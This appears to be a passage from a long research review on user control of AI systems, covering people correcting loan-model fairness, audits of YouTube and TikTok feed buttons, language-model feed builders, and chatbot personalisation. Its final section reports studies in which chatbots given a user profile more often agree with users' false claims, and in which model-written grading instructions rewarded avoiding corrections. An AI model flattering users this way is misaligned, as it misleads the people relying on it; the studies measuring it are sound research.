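Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues describe the earliest of the three experiments in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*. They trained a model on 700 loan decisions from a financial company and tested it on another 300. The acceptance rate for foreigners was 0.854 times the rate for citizens in the company's data, but 0.718 times in the model's decisions, so training had widened the gap.

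The researchers gave 388 people 20 minutes to explore the model's decisions on the 300 test cases, without telling them what to look for. Of these, 230 suggested changes to the model's weights. When the researchers averaged everyone's suggestions, the ratio rose to 0.814, just above the 0.8 line. They also split the participants into twelve overlapping groups by their countries' cultural scores. Every group's combined suggestions raised the ratio, although for three groups it ended just below 0.8.

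Individuals did much worse. When the researchers built a separate model from each person's suggestions, 115 people raised the ratio, to 0.91 on average, and 115 lowered it, to 0.63 on average. The mean across all 230 was about 0.77, better than the original model's, but a foreign applicant's chances would have depended heavily on whose model the bank used.

Both halves gave nationality about the same weight. They differed more on other attributes, including credit risk, the type of loan and joint mortgages. Many people therefore probably changed the nationality gap by accident while trying to fix something else.

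### Correcting without seeing the effect

Taka and colleagues used more data and a more complex model that combined many decision trees. Before anyone corrected it, the model had an accuracy of 66.59% on 30,000 test cases. Its parity ratio was 0.76 for gender, 0.65 for marital status and 0.46 for age, all below 0.8.

The 58 participants had 20 minutes to mark decisions as fair or unfair, and 49 of them also changed weights. The researchers tried three ways of using this feedback: all the marks, only the "unfair" marks, or the marks together with the new weights. They gave the corrections extra influence in training so that the 70,000 original cases would not drown them out. Pooling everyone's "unfair" marks had these effects:

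| | Parity ratio | Equal opportunity difference | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.15 → 0.14 |
| Marital status | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.27 → 0.24 |
| Age | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.43 → 0.43 |

Nothing in the table got worse, but no ratio came close to crossing 0.8. If the age groups had been the same size, the model would have accepted 47 people in the least favoured group for every 100 in the most favoured, up from 46. Accuracy fell to 64.95%, which meant about 490 more mistakes in the 30,000 test cases. The other two methods reduced accuracy less. Across all three, the parity ratio rose by about 2% on average and the equal opportunity difference shrank by about 7%.

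The personal models improved less on average, and about a quarter of them became less fair on gender by the parity ratio. Most of the participants who made those models also worsened the ratio for marital status or age. Nearly everyone narrowed the gap between men and women in average odds, so some people made their model fairer on gender by one measure and less fair by the other. The participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not explain who improved the model.

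These personal results are also less precise than they look. A model's scores could jump up or down after each correction, and one participant made only six corrections. To smooth out these jumps, the researchers averaged each person's scores over all versions of the model. The average describes the general direction of a person's corrections better than it describes their final model.

### Showing people what they changed

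The participants had never seen what their corrections did, so Taka and colleagues ran another study with 66 people. Each time someone marked a decision as unfair or changed a weight, the software retrained that person's model and showed its new accuracy, parity ratio and average odds difference. Participants could undo their latest correction if they disliked the result.

If a lack of information had been the main problem, these models should have become clearly fairer. The parity ratios of the pooled models tell a different story:

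| | Before | "Unfair" marks only | Marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Fairness improved only for marital status, and only when the researchers left out the weights. They describe the gender ratio as still above 0.8, which is true in the middle column but not in the last. With weights included, accuracy also fell, from 69.9% to 68.0%, and the average odds difference for gender rose from 0.14 to 0.20.

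These results are not directly comparable with those of the 58-person study, because the model started out fairer and the researchers trained it on a different and much smaller sample. They therefore don't show that feedback made people worse at the task, but they count against the hope that a live display would be enough.

Whether the personal models became fairer also depended on the measure. For age, their parity ratio got worse by 6% to 7% on average, while their average odds difference improved by 5% to 7%. A participant watching both numbers could have seen the same correction improve one and worsen the other, and nothing on the screen indicated which mattered more.

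Many participants also had a different idea of fairness from the one behind the measures they were shown. Before they began, 31 of the 66 said people should get the same treatment whether or not the law protects them. Only 25 chose the view closest to those measures, that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged. Afterwards, 17 people complained of too much information or too little time, and 35 said they had relied on looking through applications and judging intuitively. Taka and colleagues recommend giving people at least an hour.

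Seeing a gap may even persuade some people that it is justified. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in two racial groups. When participants had no information about differences between the groups, or learned that there were none, they preferred a system that was equally accurate for both. When they learned that separate models for the two groups differed in accuracy, they often rated a system that kept the difference as fairer. Similarly, a participant in the loan study who saw that the model accepted fewer young people could have concluded that young people were riskier borrowers. Many participants in the cancer study came from a university engineering department or data science groups, so the general public might answer differently.

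More explanation can also make people too trusting. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found that the share of people who rated an unfair model as fair was highest in the two groups that received the most explanatory information. Only three participants showed even a partial understanding of what mattered most to the model's predictions. But too much trust is less likely to explain the loan results, because the 66 participants in the loan study rated their trust in the AI at only about 3 out of 7.

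### What people were trying to fix

Many participants seem to have cared about whether applicants could afford their loans. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, 26% mentioned affordability when explaining how they judged fairness, compared with 16% who mentioned equality of opportunity. In the 58-person study, 22 people changed the weight of income, proposing on average to roughly quadruple it. The 23 people who changed the weight of owning property also wanted it to count for much more. These changes are sensible for someone who wants loans to go to people who can repay, but they could widen the age gap if younger applicants earn less and own less.

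Others wanted the model to ignore certain facts. The 28 people who changed the weight of gender cut it by 73% on average. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, where they helped 18 people turn their ideas of fairness into 47 precise criteria. The largest group of 18 criteria concerned how the model used its information, and 10 of those would have removed some of it. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign worker status and whether the applicant had given a telephone number.

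Removing gender from a model does not guarantee women fairer treatment. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US company whose model excluded race and gender, as fair lending law requires. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Including race and gender would have corrected both errors. But anyone who believes lenders should never consider gender would call that correction unfair. The correction would also probably have raised prices for Black borrowers, who had benefited from the error.

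A low score on a group fairness measure therefore does not prove that someone corrected the model badly, since they may have had a different goal and achieved it. Applicants in the group that fared worse after the correction would still get fewer loans.

### Agreeing on a measure

Researchers can ask people to choose a fairness measure directly instead of inferring what they want from their corrections. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, interviewed 30 people without AI expertise about a credit model. They set aside four who judged fairness by affordability, because that concerns how the model should work more than how its results differ between groups. The other 26 chose which attributes to check for unfairness, how to measure it, and how much of it they would accept.

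None of the participants chose demographic parity, although experts use it widely. The most popular choice was counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a decision would stay the same if one attribute, such as the applicant's age, were different. Participants wanted to check about six attributes each on average, and 20 of the 26 used different measures for different attributes. One person used four measures for four attributes. Participants also tended to be strict. Those who applied counterfactual fairness to age, for instance, would accept a deviation of only 6% on average. A lender would struggle to meet all of one person's demands at once, let alone those of a group whose demands differ.

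Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, tested whether groups could agree on how to measure fairness. They explained eight fairness measures to 18 people, recorded each person's favourites, and then put people with different preferences into three teams. Again, nobody had ranked demographic parity first. The most common first choice was conditional statistical parity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having the same type of job.

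One team narrowed its options by majority vote and agreed to use conditional statistical parity first, then counterfactual fairness if an individual complained. Another team required unanimity but couldn't reach it, because nobody changed their mind after hearing the others. It resolved the deadlock by combining conditional statistical parity with two measures of individual fairness. The third team held a debate, which a few members dominated, and ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

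All three teams reached agreement by combining measures rather than giving one up. That may be a good compromise, but the researchers had asked for a unanimous result, and they did not retrain a model to see how the compromises would affect applicants. Negotiation at least reveals disagreements that would be hidden by averaging people's weights or by pooling their corrections into one training set, where two people may have marked the same application in opposite ways.

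People may also agree on measures they do not fully understand. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard for checking software that suggests vacancies. The researchers had planted biases in the artificial data, so they knew the right answers. Participants could use sliders to set how much each of four measures counted towards an overall fairness score. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the task did better. But the median score on a test of how the measures and the dashboard worked was only 39.6% beforehand and 43.2% afterwards.

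This suggests that untrained people are more useful for finding a problem than for fixing it. The loan results partly fit that pattern. Nakao and colleagues' participants marked a larger share of decisions about foreigners as unfair than of decisions about citizens, but half of those who then changed the weights made the nationality gap worse.

### Somebody else's loan

The case for personal settings is strongest when the person who chooses a setting also bears its consequences. In the loan experiments, the consequences would fall on applicants. The participants would never meet them or find out whether a loan had helped or harmed them.

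People's corrections can make a model reject applicants it would otherwise have accepted. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, about two-thirds of the "unfair" marks were on applications the model had accepted. That study changed the model using only the weights people suggested, not these marks. Under the method of Taka and colleagues, however, marking an acceptance as unfair trains the model to reject similar people.

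Most people seem to take the task seriously even when they have nothing to gain. In the study where 18 people wrote their own criteria, 13 deliberately imagined how the system might treat others, while five drew on their own disadvantages. One of the five said a lender had rejected them for being an immigrant. But none of these participants had a loan at stake. In the interviews about choosing measures, the researchers did not tell people how the model would rate them, because earlier research had found that people consider a system fairer when it decides in their favour. A real applicant, or a loan officer with a sales target, might make very different corrections.

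Some users might deliberately try to make a model discriminate. Taka and colleagues suggest that a lender could ignore people who consistently give bad feedback, but they point out that what counts as bad depends on the measure. If the lender kept only the corrections that raised its preferred score, it would protect applicants from some harmful changes. But it would also be deciding what fairness means, when user control was supposed to let users decide that.

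## Whether feed controls work and what people do with them

User control works only partly in feeds, though they ought to be one of the easier places for it to succeed. Someone who adjusts her own feed can judge the result within minutes, whereas the people who corrected the loan models never found out what happened to an applicant. Simulated accounts that repeatedly pressed "Not interested" got rid of most of the videos they were rejecting, but the same button helped real people much less, and many did not know it existed. When people could describe a feed in their own words, they often left out something they cared about.

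### What users can set

The newest controls accept written requests. Meta offers Your Algorithm on Instagram and Facebook, and Your Algo on Threads. In September 2026 Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the middleware paper by Hogg and colleagues, introduced MySky, a feed tool for Bluesky.

Older controls are mostly buttons. When researchers tested YouTube in 2022, each home-page recommendation had a menu with "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". Users could also dislike a video or delete it from their watch history. TikTok lets people refresh their feed, block keywords and mark a video "Not Interested", but that last option appears only in the "Share" menu or after a long press on the video.

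A person has to see an unwanted video before she can reject it with a button like this. She can make a written request before seeing one, but in Your Algorithm its effect is temporary. Neither the button nor the request changes the software's goal.

Outside researchers have had years to study feed controls, and their audits give the clearest evidence on whether a control works as labelled.

### Two verdicts on YouTube

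Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's feed controls with 22,722 volunteers in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every recommended video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension pressed, in the background, whichever YouTube control the researchers had randomly assigned to that volunteer. Research assistants and a machine-learning model then judged whether later recommendations resembled the videos people had rejected.

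Mozilla concluded that the controls barely worked. The most effective one prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations similar to videos users had rejected, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. One user removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their history. Over the next three months, YouTube kept recommending videos about people who had swallowed things they shouldn't have, and at one point it recommended the cookie dough video again. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3% of participants saw no change in their recommendations.

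*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) got a much better result with 140 simulated accounts run in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic: the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), atheism that attacks religion, left-wing US politics, or right-wing US politics. It then used one method 40 times in a row to try to get rid of that topic. For example, an account using "Not interested" loaded the home page, pressed the button on the first video whose channel was on a list for that topic, and reloaded the page.

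Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults who use YouTube about whether they knew of each control. The two studies and the survey give this picture:

| Control | Lookalikes prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) | Users who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Delete from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
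| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones | 94% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |

The 88% drop is large, but it comes from a fairly small number of recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten on each home page, for five accounts per topic, and their percentages imply that unwanted recommendations fell from 57 to 7 out of 200. The topic's share did not fall for accounts that only reloaded the page.

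The results differ so much partly because the studies measured different things. Mozilla measured how many similar videos people saw after rejecting one. Liu and colleagues measured how much of a topic remained after they had used an account only to reject videos on it, without playing any more of them. The whole run took less than six hours. Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube normally, and as Liu and colleagues point out, some may have watched videos like the ones they had rejected, or pressed YouTube's own buttons as well.

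The studies even differ on which button works best. In the simulations, "Don't recommend channel" removed almost everything from the channels an account had rejected, but other channels on the same topic took their place. If similar videos tend to come from the same channel, as they may well do, that button would score well in Mozilla's test and less well in the simulations. Someone tired of one YouTuber may need a different button from someone tired of politics, and the labels don't make that especially clear.

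Mozilla's figures are probably the better guide for someone who presses a button now and then. The simulations show what the button can do for an unusually patient user, and even then none of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues always checked these while a video on the unwanted topic was playing, and they suspect that the current video affects them more than anything the user has done before.

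### Leaving a topic on TikTok

Working out what a button does by comparing two people's feeds is hard, because no two people have watched the same videos. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) got around this by cloning TikTok accounts. They recorded the data that the app sent to TikTok while one account watched and skipped videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. In a test, four clones were shown about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history. The researchers could then give several accounts the same viewing history and have each one behave differently.

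Each run had three phases of 200 videos. The researchers did five runs for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting.

In the first phase, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its "For You" feed, TikTok's home screen, watching everything on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. The feed adapted quickly. An account that watched betting videos got 89 of them out of 200, while an account that skipped everything got 3. The figures were 89 and 17 for cooking, and 76 and 3 for fitness.

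In the second phase, clones of the interested account tried to leave the topic. Two skipped every video, and two others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". Both methods reduced the topic over time, and the button did significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs. In a separate test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for clones that skipped it, and 4.75% for clones that used the button, which was close to the level for an account with no history. The last result is encouraging because those clones had watched the cooking videos before rejecting them, so the explicit signal seems to have outweighed the implicit one.

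In the third phase, one account in each pair carried on as before and the second went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the second account got significantly more videos on the topic than the first.

| Topic | Runs where the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
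| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping, but in only 5 of 15 after using the button. This may be partly because an account that has removed nearly all the betting videos from its feed has few chances to show renewed interest in them. A shortage of videos might also explain why betting returned less often than cooking, since TikTok carries less betting content and has rules limiting it.

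The test was also strict, so it would have missed smaller returns of a topic. If the account that kept rejecting a topic saw 10 videos about it, its partner would have had to see about 25 before the difference counted. But a relapse in this sense means only that the partner saw clearly more of the topic than the account that kept rejecting it, not necessarily that the topic took over the feed again.

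The accounts were also unusual in that they had one interest, never liked a video or followed anyone, and did not replace the topic they were leaving with another. A real person who gives up on fitness videos might start watching gardening ones, which would help push fitness videos out of the feed. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict TikTok users who find the button useless. A statistically detectable change can still disappoint someone who expected the videos to stop.

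### How a feed strengthens a preference

The first and third phases both involve the loop behind preference reinforcement. The software shows a few videos on a topic, the person watches them, and the software counts this as interest and shows more, which gives the person more to watch.

A simplified example shows how far this can go without any change in the person. Suppose 10 of the 100 videos in a man's feed are about betting. He finishes 60% of the betting videos he sees and 30% of the others, which comes to 6 betting videos and 27 others. Betting is now 18% of what he has watched. If the software fills his next 100 places in the same proportion, the number of betting videos goes like this:

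| Round | Betting videos out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 31 |
| 4 | 47 |
| 5 | 64 |

His interest in betting stays the same from round 1 to round 5. He is always twice as likely to finish a betting video as any other. But the software applies that factor of two again each round, to a feed that already reflects it from earlier rounds. If *s* is betting's share of the feed, the ratio *s*/(1 − *s*) doubles each time, from 1/9 to 2/9, 4/9, 8/9 and 16/9.

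Now suppose he presses "Not interested" until his feed is back down to 10 betting videos, and his habits stay the same. Four rounds later it has 64 again. In this example the button changed what was in his feed but not how the software learns from him, so he would have to keep pressing it.

Real feeds are less extreme. On YouTube, the simulated accounts' topics never filled more than half of the recommendations, even after 40 videos in a row. TikTok's software may also keep applying a rejection for some time, which would be another reason the rejected topic did not return for most of the accounts that used the button. Because simulated accounts have no tastes to change, neither audit can show the more worrying kind of reinforcement, in which a person who sees more betting videos comes to want more of them.

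A feed is not necessarily wrong to bring back a topic that a user has rejected. A woman who rejected recipes in January and watches them to the end in March may like recipes again, and she would be annoyed if the software ignored her. A man who is trying to stop gambling might watch betting videos in exactly the same way. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people express in words, from revealed preferences, which others infer from their behaviour. The software receives the same signal from both viewers, even though it is a good guide only to what the woman wants.

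Platforms could let people keep some requests in force until they explicitly ask to undo them. TikTok's keyword filters may come closer to this than the button does, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test them.

### Describing a feed in words

A feed built entirely from written instructions would avoid the problem, because what a person watched could not override what she had asked for. In the field study of *Bonsai*, a tool that turns a description into a Bluesky feed, one participant was glad to be able to like or repost something without worrying about how it would affect future recommendations. Others no longer felt they had to manage their feed through the accounts they followed, some of which they followed only to be polite.

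But people found it hard to say what they wanted. One struggled to describe their sense of humour. Another wanted less news about a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it. A third said it "just feels bad" to write the rules of an echo chamber explicitly, but admitted that they were always creating one anyway.

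Of the 15 participants, five were happy with their first feed and hardly touched it again. Four put in more work and thought it was worth it. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one. Some of these feeds fell short because participants asked for things the tool could not do, such as finding people who lived nearby.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, blame much of the difficulty on what they call an articulation gap. People think they know what they want, but they describe it too loosely and do not foresee which unwanted posts their description will let in. One participant asked for sports scores and injury reports, forgot to say which sports, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer.

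The researchers tried to close the gap by having a language model interview users. Users answer questions about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then the qualities of a good post, such as its tone. After each answer, they rate how important that preference is. The sports fan named four leagues when asked, and much preferred the resulting feed.

To test the interview, 400 people first wrote an ordinary description of a feed. Half then did the interview. The other half wrote a second description, with a list of things to consider. Software built two feeds for each person from the same stock of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants compared them without labels:

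| Second method | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the feed from their first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written description with guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview improved people's feeds, but the written guidance made little difference. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds from their first descriptions. These gains are modest given how many questions people had to answer, although participants did not find the interview more demanding than writing the second description and reported slightly less frustration.

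An earlier version of the interview had done worse, with 40% of people preferring the interview feed and 38% preferring the feed from their original description. The interviewer often drew out details that people did not much care about and gave those details too much weight. One person who had asked for positive posts about discovering new things ended up with a long specification about high fashion, and preferred the feed from their original three sentences. The researchers then added the importance ratings, which may have helped, but some users of the later version still complained that their feeds were repetitive.

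Popowski and colleagues compared each feed only with another that the same person had described, not with the person's normal feed on X or Instagram. The study therefore shows that an interview is better than a blank box, but not whether either is better than what people already have. The researchers also measured satisfaction only once, a few minutes after participants built the feeds. Some participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it.

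### What buttons and sliders miss

Pressing a button takes less thought than writing a description, but it leaves out the person's reasons. Goyal and colleagues saw this repeatedly with Pilot, their Bluesky feed-building tool. One person chose "rarely show" for posts in a language they could not read, and the software treated this as a dislike of art and design. Another marked down a post because they did not trust its source, but the button could only record a dislike of the subject.

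Keywords caused problems because the software matched them too literally. One participant excluded a word about diet, which emptied their feed. Switching the same rule to match by meaning brought the posts back. Participants did well with a feature that let them click on the part of a post they were reacting to. On a post about Elon Musk and podcasts, for example, they could ask for more of one and less of the other.

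Six of the ten participants in the comparison of Pilot's three versions wanted more variety, better balance or a regular supply of new things, which none of the versions offered. One liked the idea of "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me". The interview tool could not satisfy requests like this either, because it scored posts one at a time, and "Diversity of Content" had been dropped from Alexandria's list of values for much the same reason. All these tools seem to systematically favour narrower feeds, because a person can easily ask for less of something but has no direct way to ask for a feed that is varied as a whole.

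Another question is whether people can tell that a slider has done anything. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes two experiments with sliders for 19 basic human values from the work of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, achievement and tradition. As with Alexandria, software rated posts from each participant's own X feed for these values and reordered them.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw X's ranking beside one based on a single value that mattered to them, and they correctly picked out the value-based one 76% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to recognise the feed that followed their settings. They were right 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved several.

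Guessing would give 50%, so these results are weaker than they sound. If people either recognised their feed or guessed, those who moved one slider recognised it about 45% of the time, and those who moved several did so about 23% of the time. People could not easily see that their feed had changed in the way they asked, even though it had certainly changed. Among people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between the new ranking and X's was 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

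People's settings correlated moderately with their answers to a 57-item questionnaire about their values (0.39 on average). But the experiments mainly measured whether people recognised their feeds, not whether they liked them better. A person who cannot recognise the effect of her own settings will also have trouble noticing when the software has misinterpreted them.

### When people get the choice of a filter

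A control can also change how people feel about a feed without changing the feed. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026), in *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, showed people identical posts from a made-up platform, after giving half of them the option to filter out toxic political content. Those given the option were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who were never offered it.

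Everyone saw the same posts, so the filter cannot have made the content more hostile. Alqabandi and colleagues think the choice raised people's expectations, so they judged the posts more strictly. Some may also have given harsh ratings to try to train the algorithm. But the comparison depends on identifying people in the other group who would have chosen the filter, because people who want to avoid toxic politics may already be more sensitive to it.

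Even a filter that worked might not solve this. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than did people who saw a mixture of positive and negative ones. Perhaps a mildly irritable post stands out more when there is nothing worse nearby.

This makes users' answers a less reliable way to judge whether controls work. A company that measured satisfaction could report success with a filter that did nothing, much like the placebo controls König mentions. A researcher who measured how hostile the posts seemed might conclude that a good filter had failed.

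Popowski and colleagues found a similar effect. People who had been interviewed rated the posts in their original feeds lower than people who had only written descriptions. The researchers suggest that having to think about what they wanted made the interviewees pickier. The interviewees still preferred their new feeds on average, so higher expectations need not cancel out a real improvement.

### Who uses the controls

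Many people never try some of YouTube's controls because they don't know about them. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of American adults who use YouTube did not know about "Not interested", the button that worked best in the simulations, and nearly two-thirds did not know about "Don't recommend channel". Almost everyone knew about "Dislike", which did much less to remove a topic.

Lack of knowledge seems to be a bigger obstacle to using feed controls than lack of interest. Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% said they had used it. They rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5, compared with 4.10 for "Don't recommend channel" and 2.52 for "Dislike".

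The survey had 300 paid online participants. The researchers adjusted the results for age and gender because too many participants were young, but they did not adjust for education, and they published only overall figures. The results therefore don't show whether older or less educated people are more likely to miss the useful buttons, which matters if user control is supposed to make feeds fairer.

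The feed-building studies provide even less evidence about typical users. Nearly all the *Bonsai* participants were academics, and eight of the ten people who compared the versions of Pilot worked or studied in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In the *Bonsai* study, people who had built feeds before seemed more willing to keep improving them. Others were used to feeds that needed no input from them, and one said the tool had "a bit of a learning curve".

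People's willingness to adjust a feed also depends on what they are using it for. Five of the ten Pilot participants said that adjusting a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one, and one would "just close my tab and open Reddit" if it began to feel like work. Another would put a lot of effort into a feed of research papers but very little into one about travel or food. One participant agreed that the controls got in the way of reading in the simplest version, and five agreed for the fullest version. When every control was available, nine of the ten used the simple buttons on each post, and only four wrote a request in their own words.

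Most participants expected to press those buttons often while reading and to open the detailed settings only every week or two. One predicted that their quick reactions would gradually spoil the feed and that they would then have to repair it in the settings.

A company's design choices affect how often people use feed controls. Liu and colleagues report that Mozilla's volunteers were more than twice as likely to reject a video when the button was clearly visible on the recommendation. TikTok puts the most effective of the buttons tested behind a menu or a long press, so it can't reasonably conclude that a user who never presses it is happy with what she sees.

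## Whether chatbots that know their user reinforce the user's views

A feed can reinforce a user's views only through what it shows her, while a chatbot writes new answers and so can also tell her she is right. Most of the models researchers have tested agree with users more when given information about them, even when the users are wrong, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models. Researchers know much less about whether this changes users' opinions, and their results seem to conflict.

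### How a profile gets into an answer

A language model gets its information about a user from the text it is given. Each time someone sends a message, the chatbot's software assembles one long text for the model to continue. This text typically contains the provider's instructions, the user profile or some passages from past chats, the current conversation and the new message. Some systems include the whole profile every time, while others search past chats and add the passages that most closely resemble the new message. The added text changes the probability of every word in the answer.

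Suppose a man asks a chatbot, "My knee hurts, but missing the race would be giving up, wouldn't it?" With no profile, the chatbot will probably tell him to rest the knee. If the profile describes a competitive runner who admires people who push through pain, an answer that praises his determination becomes more likely. This can happen without any instruction to agree with him, because companies train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and the profile is a clue to which answer he would prefer.

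The way models handle stored memories may also contribute. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found that, after adjusting for length, models gave stored memories more than twice as much weight as the user's question. These weights are an imperfect guide to what shapes an answer. The memory software also retrieved memories when none were relevant.

### When agreement is a fault

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user when the chatbot should correct or qualify what the user said. For example, a chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but not if it agrees that Canberra is. If a user says she likes short emails, there is nothing to correct, so going along with her is not sycophantic either. Sycophancy therefore cannot be measured only by counting how often a chatbot agrees.

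The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by labelling the user's claims before any model replied. The researchers generated 3,298 test messages for 953 fictional people. Each message tried to get a chatbot to agree with a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. The claims concerned facts, moral disputes, the user's opinion of herself, her work, or the nature of AI. The messages used tactics such as flattery, hostility and emotional pressure, and varied in how much was at stake and how open the user seemed to disagreement.

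Another language model graded the replies. It sorted them into seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, even if it only politely ignored the claim. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 replies. Its mistakes are large enough to matter relative to the effects in this study, but they would create a difference between replies with and without a user profile only if they were more common with a profile.

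### Seven more wrong agreements in a hundred

Each of 14 models answered the same messages with different material placed in front of them. The long conversations in this table ran to about 32,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes:

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
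| The user's own profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding, with no profile | −1.45 |

The biggest rise was about seven more wrong agreements per hundred replies. It occurred in all 14 models, but its size ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

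A personal conversation increased inappropriate agreement even when it was someone else's, so the model can't have been tailoring its answer to the user's known opinions in that case. Perhaps a long chat about someone's life makes an accommodating reply more likely no matter who asks next, but the study does not establish why.

The models were also more likely to agree inappropriately with people who seemed less open to disagreement. With no added material, they did so for 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness and 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. Higher stakes did not reduce the effect of a profile, which added 6.99 points to the rate of inappropriate agreement when the stakes were high and 6.94 when they were medium.

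The researchers wrote each message to get a chatbot to agree with the person in the matching profile. Most everyday questions are not designed to do this, so the 6.97 points measure how easily a profile sways these models, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different.

### A weak pull from human raters

A common explanation for sycophancy is that human raters like answers that agree with them, and training passes that preference on to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three datasets in which people chose between answers, including the Anthropic data behind the 2022 paper on training a helpful assistant.

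| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate, but there were exceptions. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter on Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won for such claims. The researchers did not train a model on these choices, so they cannot say how far training would magnify a small preference.

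Companies also use language models as judges during training, and the provider's wording can matter there too. In the same study, Claude Opus wrote grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without any mention of sycophancy in what it was told. Its instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 rounds of training, small models trained on instructions like these agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite instructions. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

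### The options a profile leaves out

A chatbot can also reinforce someone's habits by not mentioning alternatives. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* with a test called PRISK. They put 100 requests for advice to chatbots on behalf of 50 users with different profiles, pooled everything the chatbots suggested, and marked which suggestions would be useful to each user. Then they counted how many of each user's useful suggestions appeared in the answers that user got.

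PRISK compares four conditions: no information about the user, a profile, memories retrieved from past chats, and both. It also scores how well answers avoid irrelevant personal references and resist sycophancy. Averaged over the 13 models, the scores out of 100 were:

| | No information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful suggestions included | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
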